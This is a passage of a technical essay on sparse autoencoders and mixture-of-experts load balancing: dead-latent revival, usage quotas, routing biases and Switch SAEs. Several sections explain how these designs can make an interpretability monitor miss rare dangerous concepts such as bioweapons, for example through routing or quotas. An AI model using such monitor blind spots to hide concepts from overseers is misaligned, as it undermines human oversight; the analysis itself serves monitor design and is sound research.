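Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier choices missed. In the same benchmark, their latents matched the known concepts poorly, even though these SAEs never had dead latents and reconstructed the activations better than any other design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs improved their reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between concept directions.

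### What revived latents learn

None of these studies scored revived latents separately. The closest evidence is about latents that appear in only some training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from two SAEs with 32,768 latents, and the test measured how well the description separated 100 texts on which the latent fired from 100 on which it did not. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant share of those found in only one SAE also scored well.

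Any single run therefore misses some interpretable latents, and revival could recover some of them. But a revived latent that resembles nothing in other runs is, on average, harder to interpret.

Even a good interpretability score would not show that a revived latent had learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on SAEs whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values during training. At most 1 per cent of their latents were dead, and descriptions written by a language model fitted the live latents about as well as they fitted those of fully trained SAEs.

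A better test would track every latent that resampling or AuxK revived and compare it with known concepts, which SynthSAEBench makes possible. The control group would be dead latents reset to random directions. If the revived latents detected no more concepts than the control group, the benefit would come from having more latents in use, not from aiming them at the reconstruction error.

### When a perfect detector counts as dead

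The methods also assume that a latent that stays silent for long enough has failed. If a concept occurs independently on a fraction *p* of tokens, a perfect detector stays silent for *W* tokens with probability

$$P(\text{silent})=(1-p)^W\approx e^{-pW}$$

The table applies this to the usual window of 10 million tokens. The third column assumes four separate checks during training, as in Gao and colleagues' resampled SAEs, and a detector that already exists by the first check. The last column uses the 40 billion tokens on which they trained their largest SAE.

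| Concept frequency | Chance of counting as dead at one check | Chance of passing four checks | Expected occurrences in 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | over 99.9% | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 16% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 0.008% | 400 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 0.000001% | 40 |

If resampling erased a detector of a one-in-a-billion concept, the SAE would have to relearn it from the few remaining occurrences, and resampling would probably erase it again at the next check. Rare subjects also tend to cluster in a few documents, which makes long gaps between occurrences more likely unless training shuffles the tokens thoroughly. A window of 3 billion tokens would reduce the chance of wrongly labelling such a detector dead to 5 per cent, but truly dead latents would then go unused for at least 7.5 per cent of the training run before being resampled.

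AuxK is gentler because it adjusts weights instead of replacing them, but the adjustments could still add up. In the dictionary of 16 million latents, the 7 per cent that are dead number about 1.1 million. If AuxK updates 512 of them on each token and the updates are spread evenly, each dead latent is updated on about 460,000 of every billion tokens. Only one token in that billion would contain the one-in-a-billion concept, even if a latent detected it perfectly. AuxK's small weight reduces the effect of each update, and a well-aimed detector may score too low on ordinary tokens to be chosen often. Even so, the great majority of its updates would push it towards detecting something else.

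These are inferences from the training rules. None of the studies planted a rare concept, gave it a good latent and watched what happened. Gao and colleagues regard one firing per 10 million tokens as a minimum rate in some sense, because latents that fire less often get AuxK updates, though they add that AuxK's small weight may allow lower rates. They measured firing rates over only 15 million tokens, too few to show whether detectors of much rarer concepts had survived.

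### A rare concept's share of the error

Revival could still help if it turned idle latents into detectors of rare concepts that the dictionary lacks. AuxK seems well suited to this because it trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, though that error contains much more than missing concepts, and a rare concept contributes to it on very few tokens.

Suppose that a missing concept adds 0.1 to the squared error whenever it occurs, and that the average squared error per token is 0.2. If the concept occurs once in a million tokens, it accounts for one part in 2 million of the total error. If the live latents improve until the average error is 0.01, the concept's share rises 20-fold, to one part in 100,000. That increase is far too small to offset the concept's rarity. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the final share is one part in 100 million.

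Gao and colleagues' version of AuxK removes most or all of this advantage. It normalizes the loss separately for each token, so a token with an unusually large error gets little or no extra weight. The concept's share of the auxiliary loss is then no larger than its frequency, about one in a million or a billion. The dead latents will mostly learn from errors that recur on many tokens, such as errors in the finer details of common concepts.

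Resampling might do better for moderately rare concepts, because it can aim a whole latent at a single badly reconstructed token. Suppose resampling picks tokens in proportion to their error, and tokens with the missing concept have ten times the average error. If a million latents are reset at once, about ten should be assigned to a one-in-a-million concept, provided the pool of tokens is large enough to contain the concept at about its true frequency. The table above suggests that a good detector of such a concept would not be reset at later checks. For a one-in-a-billion concept, the expected number is 0.01, and the next check would almost certainly reset any latent that was assigned to it.

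## How experts are kept in use, and what it costs

AuxK and resampling act on latents that have already stopped firing. Developers of MoE models instead try to keep experts from falling idle by influencing how the router divides tokens throughout training. They do this because an expert needs tokens to learn from and because, when experts run on separate devices, the layer can't finish until the busiest device does.

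Suppose a layer has four experts on four devices and sends each token to one expert. Of 100 tokens, the experts receive 70, 20, 10 and 0. The busiest expert has 70 tokens instead of the 25 it would get from an even split, so the layer takes about 2.8 times as long. The fourth expert learns nothing. Slow processing and idle experts do not always occur together. If one of 64 experts is idle and the other 63 share the tokens evenly, each busy expert has only 1.6 per cent more work than its even share, so the layer hardly slows down even though one expert is wasted.

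In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) measure imbalance by the maximal violation, which is the busiest expert's load in excess of an even share, divided by that share. It is 1.8 in the four-expert example but only 0.016 in the other example. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) warn that a router can therefore look balanced while sending some experts very few tokens. They also report the fraction of experts they call dead, which receive less than 1 per cent of an even share, and the fraction they call under-trained, which receive less than 25 per cent.

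Li notes that developers can even out the hardware load by copying busy experts or moving them between devices, without changing which expert the router chooses for each token. These methods don't help an expert that receives no tokens.

### Noise and the load-balancing loss

Shazeer and colleagues used an early remedy, noisy routing, in 2017. The router adds random noise to each expert's score before selecting the highest. If the noise on each score is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, an expert that scores 1 below another still outranks it 24 per cent of the time, but one that scores 5 below does so only 0.02 per cent of the time. Noise can therefore keep experts with close scores in training, but it hardly helps an expert that has fallen far behind. It also does not respond to load, so it does not reliably even out the hardware's work.

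The load-balancing loss does respond to load. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, describe the standard form as

$$L_{\text{bal}}=\alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is expert *i*'s share of the assignments in a batch, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it before selection. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the loss.

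In the four-expert example, the shares are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the average probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the sum of the products is 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.015 + 0 = 0.415, so the loss is 1.66$\alpha$. With an even load and equal probabilities, it would be $\alpha$.

The shares $f_i$ come from counting, so they have no gradient, and the router learns only through the probabilities. For one token in a batch of *T*, with probabilities $p_i$ over all the experts, Hou and Yurtsever's derivation gives

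$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_i}=\frac{\alpha}{T}\,p_i\Big(Nf_i-\sum_j p_j N f_j\Big)$$

If the token's probabilities equal the averages above, the gradients for the four scores are 0.57, −0.22, −0.19 and −0.17, each multiplied by $\alpha/T$. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the score of expert 1 and raises the other three. Expert 4's score rises even though the router sent it no tokens, so the loss can break the feedback loop. Expert 4's own weights still get no gradient until a token reaches it.

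The factor $p_i$ is a weakness because it means the most neglected experts get the least help. If the router gave expert 4 a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, that expert's score would rise only about a hundredth as fast.

The loss also conflicts with the main training goal. Hou and Yurtsever point out that if an uneven load improves predictions, the two gradients cancel while some imbalance remains. A larger loss weight $\alpha$ shrinks this imbalance but never removes it. When Wang and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.01, small values led to routing collapse and large ones made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

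Applying the loss to each batch separately can also penalise a useful division of labour. Suppose one expert handles code and another handles prose, and each batch contains only one of the two. In a batch of code, the shares are 1 and 0. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.8$\alpha$, and it is the same in a batch of prose. If the loss were computed over both batches together, the load would be even and the loss would be $\alpha$.

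Chen and colleagues replace $f_i$ with a quantity based on a running average of the router's probabilities, so that the loss encourages balance over the whole training data. Their method outperformed the standard loss in pretraining and in fine-tuning the 16-billion-parameter model Moonlight. It is better suited to training than to using hardware efficiently, because a load that is even over many batches can still overload a device in a single batch.

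### Capacity limits

A capacity limit acts directly on the hardware problem. Each expert may process at most

$$C=c\,\frac{kT}{N}$$

tokens in a batch of *T*, where *k* of the *N* experts run on each token. The capacity factor *c* is the ratio of this ceiling to the even share. According to Li and colleagues, a common choice is 2. In the four-expert example this gives each expert 50 places, so expert 1 has 20 tokens too many. The layer has 200 places for 100 tokens, so at least half of them stay empty.

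Some systems send the excess tokens to the next-best expert with room. Others drop them, so the tokens skip the experts and pass unchanged to the next layer. Dropping tokens caps the hardware load, but expert 4 still receives none. Rerouting helps expert 4 only if it is the next choice for some of the excess tokens.

Newer software can process uneven loads without dropping any tokens. In their 2,000 training runs, Li and colleagues found that this dropless routing gave a small but consistent improvement over routing that drops tokens, except with 1,024 experts, where the two performed about equally well. Dropless routing removes the ceiling on each expert's load, so developers who use it need another way to keep experts in use.

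### Letting experts choose tokens

Under expert choice, the rule that Ayonrinde adapted for dictionaries, each expert takes the $kT/N$ tokens that score highest for it. In the four-expert example, every expert takes 25 tokens. This keeps every expert in training and the hardware load exactly even in every batch.

When experts choose their tokens, each expert has to fill its places even if few tokens suit it, and some tokens may be picked by several experts and others by none. A more serious problem for language models is that the processing of a token can depend on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. Suppose an expert has one place, and the first token of a text scores 0.6 for it. The expert takes that token if the second token scores 0.4, but not if the second scores 0.9.

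Wang and colleagues calculate how much information can leak in this way. A layer with 16 experts, two of them active per token on average, can leak more than 5.6 bits per token, and nine such layers can leak about 50 bits, while 15 bits are enough to identify one token in their vocabulary of 32,000. A model could lower its training loss by learning to use the leak, but this would not help it generate new text, because the later tokens do not exist yet. Li writes that expert choice has not replaced top-k selection in models that generate text partly because it is difficult to allocate whole batches during generation.

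### Biases in place of a loss

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that keeps top-k selection but needs no extra loss. The router adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when it selects experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After each batch, the bias changes by a fixed step *u*:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar{n}-n_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens the expert received and $\bar{n}$ is the average. Like DeSieno's conscience mechanism, the rule favours experts that have received too few tokens.

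Suppose a router sends each of four tokens to one of two experts. All four tokens score higher for expert 1, by 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The scores stay fixed, and *u* is 0.05.

| Batch | Bias of expert 1 | Bias of expert 2 | Tokens to expert 1 | Tokens to expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |

The loads are now even, so the biases stop changing. The tokens that moved had the weakest preference for expert 1. With the step of 0.001 that Wang and colleagues recommend, this would take about 75 batches.

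The bias, unlike the loss, keeps building up for as long as an expert is idle. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* explains why this must eventually bring the expert back into use when a sigmoid function keeps scores between 0 and 1. An expert whose bias exceeds another's by more than 1 outranks it on every token. With a step of 0.001, the biases of an idle expert and an overloaded one would differ by 1 after 500 batches. The method therefore keeps experts in training over the long run. It also evens out the hardware load, but with a delay, because each bias responds to earlier batches.

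Wang and colleagues reduced the maximal violation from 0.72 with the loss to 0.04 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in one with 3 billion. Perplexity fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger.

Wang and colleagues found that the biases adapted slowly with a step of 0.0001 and fluctuated late in training with a step of 0.01. Li and colleagues found that a step of 0.001 could make models with 512 or more experts worse, and suggest that it is too coarse for them. If a softmax divides the scores among 1,024 experts, the average score is about 0.001, the same size as a single step.

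The bias update can also leave an expert overloaded on average, because it uses only the sign of the load error. An expert that gets twice its even share in half the batches and 0.9 times its share in the rest has an average load of 1.45 times its share. Its bias rises as often as it falls, so nothing corrects the excess. An expert that specialises in a subject confined to a few batches is underloaded in most batches, so its bias rises until the router also sends it other tokens.

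Hou and Yurtsever make each change in the bias proportional to the expert's relative error. They tested this rule by switching the training data from various text mixtures to computer code alone, halfway through 33,000 steps. After the switch, their rule brought the experts closer to balance than either the loss or the fixed step did, with similar perplexity. Wang and colleagues had already tried a proportional rule on unchanging data, where it improved balance slightly but not perplexity.

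### What the theory of biases proves

Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, give the bias a precise interpretation in work first presented in 2025. They start from an assignment problem. Let $a_{ti}$ be the score of token *t* for expert *i*, and let $x_{ti}$ be 1 if the token goes to that expert and 0 otherwise. The ideal balanced assignment solves

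$$\max_x \sum_{t,i} a_{ti}x_{ti}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i x_{ti}=k,\qquad \sum_t x_{ti}=\frac{kT}{N}$$

The first condition gives every token *k* experts, and the second gives every expert the same number of tokens. Solving this problem exactly in every layer and batch would take too long. Wang and colleagues' rule instead adjusts the biases once per batch, making popular experts less likely to be chosen and neglected ones more likely, until each receives the number of tokens it should have.

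Han and Zhong first assume that the scores stay the same from one batch to the next. Under that assumption, whenever a token changes experts, it moves from an overloaded expert to an underloaded one. With a small enough step, every expert's load comes within *N* − 1 tokens of its even share, where *N* is the number of experts. Their experiments used batches of about 262,000 tokens and sent each token to six of 64 experts. The even share was therefore 24,576 tokens, and the bound of 63 tokens is about 0.3 per cent of that.

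They then let the scores vary randomly, drawing each batch from the same fixed distributions. In this setting they prove a weaker result, that the total shortfall compared with the best fixed biases grows only logarithmically with the number of batches. The result applies to updates that are proportional to the load error and shrink over time, but most developers use a fixed step.

The router does not learn from the assignments that the biases produce in either case. In real training, moving a token to a new expert changes both that expert and its router row, which changes later scores. The theory explains why biases can balance a given set of scores, but not how balancing affects what the router and experts learn.

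### What balancing does to the router

Ahrac and colleagues measured one such effect. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, one with the balancing loss and one with biases. Both started from the same weights and had 64 experts in each MoE layer. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between the router's rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. A similarity of 1 would mean all rows point in the same direction.

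Ahrac and colleagues argue that the load-balancing loss weakens the coupling between router and experts because it gives every row of the router a gradient on every token. All rows can then accumulate what the tokens have in common.

This result is less worrying than it looks, partly because similar rows can still separate tokens well. The rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but the part they share adds the same amount to both scores and cannot affect which expert is chosen. The similarity may also have come partly or wholly from the z-loss used in the same run, a term that keeps router scores small and pushes all rows the same way. The balancing loss's gradients on a token's scores always add up to zero, as they do in the four-expert example apart from rounding. Under plain gradient descent, the balancing loss can therefore shrink the differences between rows but cannot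 push them all in the same direction. A run with the balancing loss alone would help to separate the two effects.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* uses a mathematical model to argue that balancing makes routers insensitive to shared directions. In the model, each activation is the sum of a direction $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ shared by all tokens and a part specific to the token. Assuming small router scores and independent token-specific parts, the paper proves that a router that nearly minimises a simplified balancing loss must respond to $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ equally for all experts.

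Evidence from real models partly supports this. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with a balancing loss, activations grow more alike in deeper layers, but the router responds less to the direction they share. Trinity-Mini, trained without such a loss, shows no sign of this. The two models also used different optimizers, so the balancing method may not be the only reason for the difference.

The router loses little by ignoring a direction that every token shares, because that direction doesn't distinguish one token from another. The risk is greater with small batches. If most of a batch is about medicine, most of its tokens share the direction for medicine, and the loss discourages the router from using it. The paper suggests this may be why models balanced over small batches have shown little specialisation by subject.

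The router that Ahrac and colleagues built from running averages, which they call an online K-means router, chooses the experts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the token, after adding a balancing bias. It had the lowest imbalance of the four versions they compared:

| Balancing method | Maximal violation | Training perplexity | Perplexity on web text (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss and z-loss | 0.526 | 15.09 | 20.54 |
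| Biases and a loss within each sequence | 0.102 | 15.03 | 20.44 |
| Biases alone | 0.084 | 15.01 | 20.40 |
| K-means router with biases | 0.037 | 15.40 | 21.01 |

The model with the most evenly loaded experts predicted text worst of the four, mainly because it did worse on rare words. On the rarest tenth of target tokens, its perplexity was about 6 per cent higher than with biases alone. Ahrac and colleagues expected this, because an average represents typical tokens better than unusual ones.

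### What leading open models use in 2026

Most leading open models now use biases, and some of these also use a weak balancing loss. The entries for GLM, Qwen and MiMo come from *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, which collected them from the developers' reports and released settings.

| Model | Balancing method |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | biases and a slight balancing loss within each sequence |
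| Kimi K3 | biases computed from quantiles of the router's scores |
| GLM-5.3 | biases and a balancing loss |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | balancing loss |
| MiMo-V2.6 | biases |

According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the added loss prevents extreme imbalance within individual sequences. In the model's first few layers, the choice of experts is fixed rather than learned. A hash function assigns experts according to the token's identity, so no feedback loop can develop between scores and training. But these layers cannot use context to choose experts, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about money.

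Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896 experts per token. According to Kimi's announcement of the model (2026), its method removes the need to tune a sensitive balancing setting. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains the calculation. For each token, the rule calculates the bias an expert would need to reach the selection threshold. It then sets the expert's bias so that the expert would reach the threshold for the right fraction of tokens, *k*/*N*. In the four-token example, half the tokens should go to each expert. The midpoint of expert 1's leads is 0.20, so the rule can set the difference between the biases to 0.20 in one step. With more experts, one step may not be enough, because changing one expert's bias also moves the thresholds for the others.

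Large models can still become badly unbalanced. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with both load-balancing biases and a load-balancing loss. According to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, the busiest expert in its first MoE layer received 4.8 times its even share of tokens early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. The ratio in the median layer stayed near 1.2. During reinforcement learning on MiMo-V2.6, one expert reached 16 times its even share, and the developers then froze the router.

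### Even traffic and suitable experts

Expert choice guarantees each expert a minimum number of tokens in every batch, and biases do so over many batches when scores are bounded. The balancing loss encourages a minimum without guaranteeing it, and a capacity limit sets only a maximum. None of these methods guarantees that a particular kind of input has an expert suited to it, because they count tokens without regard to what the tokens represent.

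Balancing the total load across experts does not ensure that each expert receives every kind of token. Suppose a model that processes both text and images receives a batch of 90 text tokens and 10 image tokens. One expert could take 50 text tokens while another takes the remaining 40 and all the image tokens. Their loads are equal, but the first expert receives no images. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) warns that overall balance can hide such differences and uses separate biases for text and images. This works because developers can label every token as text or image, which they could not do for a dangerous concept that nobody had identified.

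Balancing may be the reason some experts receive only one kind of input. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) found 144 experts used only for images in the model Kimi-VL. When the researchers removed the balancing biases from the trained model, the number fell to 53, but no test score changed by more than 5 points, which was within the noise.

Load counts are almost useless for judging whether rare concepts reach suitable experts. In batches of 262,000 tokens, like Han and Zhong's, a one-in-a-million concept occurs about once every four batches. If the router sent that token to the six least suitable experts instead of the six best, the load of each affected expert would change by one token out of about 24,576.

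## Should latents be given usage quotas as experts are?

Expert choice keeps every expert in use by giving it a quota of tokens to process in each batch. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE does the same for latents. But a latent for a very rare concept should be inactive in almost every batch, and a quota makes it fire on tokens unrelated to the concept.

### Sharing out a budget of matches

Suppose a batch has four tokens, a dictionary has four latents, and the SAE may activate four cells in this table of scores:

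| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A top-k SAE with *k* = 1 activates the highest score in each row, so latent 1 fires on every token and the other latents never fire. A Feature Choice SAE with a quota of one activates the highest score in each column, so latents 1, 2 and 4 fire on token A, latent 3 fires on token D, and no latent fires on B or C. Ayonrinde also proposed the Mutual Choice SAE, which activates the highest scores anywhere in the table. The four highest are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so latents 3 and 4 do not fire.

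Only Feature Choice uses all four latents. But it makes latent 4 fire on token A with a score of 0.2, although no token suits that latent.

The simplest quota is the same for every latent. Since latents in existing dictionaries fire at very different rates, Ayonrinde prefers quotas that follow a Zipf curve. The latent ranked *i* by frequency gets

$$m_i=\min\left(\left\lfloor\frac{c}{i+6.8}\right\rfloor,\ m_{\max}\right)$$

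tokens per batch. The constant *c* is set by the total budget, the brackets mean rounding down, and $m_{\max}$ caps the quotas of the most common latents.

Autoencoders had quotas before MoE models did. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) kept only the highest few per cent of each unit's activations in a batch, so that every unit learned from every batch. A classifier using 2,000 such units with a 5 per cent quota misclassified 1.20 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 1.35 per cent for one using an autoencoder with top-k selection. A 5 per cent quota is easy to fill with digits because each of the ten makes up about a tenth of the images. In a version for larger images, lowering the quota at first produced rare but useful patterns, though lowering it too far made them "too diverse and rare" to break an image into parts.

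### The GPT-2 experiments

Ayonrinde trained SAEs with 3,072 to 24,576 latents on the sixth layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. Training started under Mutual Choice, with the auxiliary losses AuxK and aux_zipf to keep latents alive. Ayonrinde then fine-tuned some of the SAEs under Feature Choice without auxiliary losses.

At equal sparsity, both designs preserved GPT-2's predictions better than top-k SAEs did, as measured by loss recovered. This is 100 per cent if replacing the activations with their reconstructions does not harm the predictions, and zero if it harms them as much as setting the activations to zero. Zipf quotas scored more than 10 per cent higher than equal quotas, which suggests that forcing all latents to fire equally often makes a dictionary worse.

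Ayonrinde reports that the Feature Choice SAEs had no dead latents. During training this is true almost by definition, because any latent with a quota of at least one fires in every batch. The result is also hard to credit to the quota, as the auxiliary losses had already been applied before fine-tuning began. GPT-2 is an easy test too, since the paper's comparison lists no dead latents for a top-k SAE with about 6,000 latents, and Simon and colleagues found almost none on GPT-2.

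The comparison also lists zero dead latents for Feature Choice SAEs with 16 million and 34 million latents, but Ayonrinde describes experiments only up to 24,576 latents. Quotas would be hard to apply at the larger sizes. With a batch of 131,072 tokens, an SAE with 34 million latents that activates 32 per token would have about 4.2 million matches to share out, fewer than one per latent. Under the Zipf formula, about 99 per cent of the latents would have their quota rounded down to zero. A batch would need about 16 million tokens to give the lowest-ranked latent a quota of one.

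Quotas also don't stop latents from duplicating one another. In the largest runs, Ayonrinde added two more losses, partly to prevent "dictionary collapse", in which many decoder directions start to align. A collapsed dictionary could have no dead latents and still represent few concepts.

### A quota and a one-in-a-million concept

Ayonrinde's settings show what a quota would do to a latent for a rare concept. Each batch had 1,536 tokens, and the paper gives the sparsity as 0.8 per cent without defining it. This most naturally means that 0.8 per cent of all token-latent pairs are active, or about 197 latents per token in the largest dictionary. It cannot mean 0.8 per cent of the activation's 768 dimensions, because that would be about six latents per token, and even the start-of-text token, which is unusually easy to reconstruct, used ten.

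An equal quota is therefore about 12 tokens per latent per batch. Under the Zipf formula, the lowest-ranked latent gets two tokens in the smallest dictionary and one in the largest. About 6,000 latents in the largest dictionary have a quota of one. But a one-in-a-million concept appears in only about one batch in 650. The table assumes a latent that always ranks its concept first.

| Quota | Firings for each occurrence of the concept | Share of firings on the concept |
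|---|---|---|
| 12 (equal quotas) | 7,800 | 0.01% |
| 2 (Zipf, 3,072 latents) | 1,300 | 0.08% |
| 1 (Zipf, 24,576 latents) | 650 | 0.15% |

Even with the smallest quota, more than 99.8 per cent of the latent's firings would be on something else.

This harms training more when the unwanted firings are stronger. Suppose the latent outputs 10 on its concept and 0.2 on one unrelated token in each of the other 650 batches, and the reconstruction errors are all the same size. A decoder update is proportional to the output multiplied by the error. If the unrelated errors all point the same way, their updates add up to 130, against 10 for the concept. If they point in random directions, their updates mostly cancel and add up to about 5. Weak firings disturb the encoder row more than the decoder, because the encoder row's updates do not shrink with the latent's output.

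Even without the quota, probably no SAE could learn the concept, because it would occur only about 15 times in Ayonrinde's 10,000 training steps.

Usage quotas suit experts better than latents. An expert can learn to do something useful with most tokens, but a latent's firing is informative to a monitor only if the latent does not fire when its concept is absent.

### Larger batches, thresholds and empty places

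Ayonrinde recommends batches large enough for each latent to be expected to fire every few batches. Larger batches make the number of times a rare concept occurs less erratic, but its latent still fires far too often because quotas grow with the batch. In a batch of a million tokens, the one-in-a-million concept would occur about once, while the Zipf quota of the lowest-ranked latent in the largest dictionary would rise from 1 to about 985.

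A much larger dictionary with fewer active latents per token would reduce the mismatch. In the example with 34 million latents, the latent ranked about two-millionth would have a quota of one per million tokens, which matches the concept's frequency. Enforcing that quota would require batches of at least a million tokens, and the concept would still be absent from about 37 per cent of million-token batches. The right latent would also need to have the right rank, but the developer doesn't know in advance which latent will represent which concept.

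Another reply is to use quotas only in training. Makhzani and Frey switched theirs off afterwards, and Ayonrinde suggests using a fixed threshold when the SAE processes a single token or text. A latent then fires whenever its score exceeds the threshold, whatever else is in the batch. This matters for monitoring because a quota also limits how often a latent can fire. If a batch contained 100 tokens about a dangerous concept, a latent with a quota of one could fire on only one of them.

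The threshold has to be high enough to exclude unrelated tokens. Suppose the latent's highest score in a batch is usually between 0.4 and 0.6, but is 5 when the concept is present. If the threshold were the average of these highest scores, about 0.51, unrelated tokens would still exceed it in nearly half of all batches. A threshold of 3 would exclude those tokens and keep the concept. But the threshold can only help if the latent learned the concept despite its unwanted firings in training.

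A fixed threshold also removes the guarantee that no latent is dead, because a latent whose score never exceeds the threshold never activates. Ayonrinde does not report how many latents were dead with a fixed threshold.

Developers could also leave places in a latent's quota empty during training when no token scores above zero. A good detector of a rare concept could then stay inactive, but so could a latent that had learned nothing. Any rule that makes every latent fire in every batch will make a rare concept's latent fire in batches where the concept is absent.

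### Choosing the highest scores in a batch

Mutual Choice avoids the unwanted firings because it doesn't require any latent to fire on a minimum number of tokens. There is more evidence for BatchTopK, a nearly identical method. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a billion tokens each from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK reconstructed both models' activations better than top-k selection and degraded their predictions less. The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

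After training, Bussmann and colleagues replaced the selection with a single threshold for the whole dictionary, equal to the lowest selected score in each batch, averaged across batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK in the same way, with a threshold estimated from training.

For a rare concept that produces high scores, BatchTopK is better than a quota because the concept's latent can fire every time the concept appears and stay silent otherwise. A concept that produces low scores may do worse than under top-k selection. Suppose its latent scores 0.5, the threshold is 0.8 and the token has few other high scores. Top-k selection would include the latent, but BatchTopK would leave it out every time. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues describe this problem in *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs* as an "activation lottery", in which a few latents with very high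 scores can crowd out more informative ones with lower scores.

This kind of selection does not prevent dead latents either. Bussmann and colleagues still trained with AuxK, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found latents firing at very long intervals in BatchTopK SAEs trained with AuxK.

### Dictionaries split into experts

Other designs borrow the whole MoE layer, including its router. The Switch SAE, introduced in 2024, divides a dictionary into *N* small top-k SAEs, which serve as its experts. A learned router assigns a probability to each expert and sends the activation to the most likely one, *j*. The reconstruction is

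$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+p_j\,E_j(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})$$

where $E_j$ is the output of that small SAE and $p_j$ is its probability. The purpose is to save computation. In an ordinary SAE, most of the work lies in scoring every latent on every token. With 24,576 latents in 32 experts, a Switch SAE scores only 768 latents per token, plus 32 experts.

Training includes the standard load-balancing loss but neither AuxK nor resampling. The loss can keep all 32 experts in use, but it has no direct effect on the latents inside them. A latent fires only if the router selects its expert and its own score is in the top *k*. Each expert could therefore receive an equal share of tokens while most of its latents were dead.

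Splitting the dictionary also creates duplicates. Since only one expert runs on each token, a concept that occurs in many kinds of text needs a latent in every expert that handles one of those kinds. If 300 common concepts each need a latent in all 32 experts, every expert has 468 latents left for other concepts. The dictionary can then represent at most 15,276 different concepts, even if all 24,576 latents are alive.

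The developers' tests on GPT-2 are consistent with this. Switch SAEs reconstructed activations worse than top-k SAEs with the same total number of latents. They did better when both used the same amount of computation, which allowed the Switch SAEs to have two to eight times as many latents as the top-k SAEs.

Routing can also make a rare concept harder to detect. Suppose the only latent for bioweapons is in an expert that handles English scientific text, and the router sends French text to another expert. The latent cannot fire on a French text about bioweapons, however strongly the model represents the concept. If the router selects the right expert for 90 per cent of a concept's occurrences, and the latent fires on 90 per cent of those, the monitor detects only 81 per cent of occurrences. And if the router spreads a one-in-a-million concept evenly over 32 experts, each expert receives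 it only once in 32 million tokens. A latent for it in one expert would then reduce the total loss by only a thirty-second as much as a latent that served every occurrence.

### Activating several experts

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tried to reduce the duplication by activating two or more experts for each token. Their Scale SAE keeps the *k* highest-scoring latents across all the active experts. A concept found in many kinds of text can then have a latent in one expert, and the router can activate that expert alongside different specialized ones.

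Scale SAE also increases the differences between the encoder rows within each expert. It splits each row into the expert's average row and a deviation from it, then multiplies the deviation by a learned factor. For example, the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) average (3, 0). Doubling their deviations gives (3, 2) and (3, −2), which lowers their cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.38.

Xu and colleagues counted a latent as redundant if its cosine similarity to another latent exceeded 0.9. They report that Scale SAE had 99 per cent less redundancy and 24 per cent lower reconstruction error than earlier SAEs built from experts. With 32 latents active, its error was 37 per cent lower than that of the next-best design. However, the top-k SAE in this comparison had only 768 latents, to match Scale SAE's computation, while Scale SAE had 24,576. The result shows that Scale SAE uses computation well, but not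 that it uses its latents as well as an ordinary dictionary of the same size.

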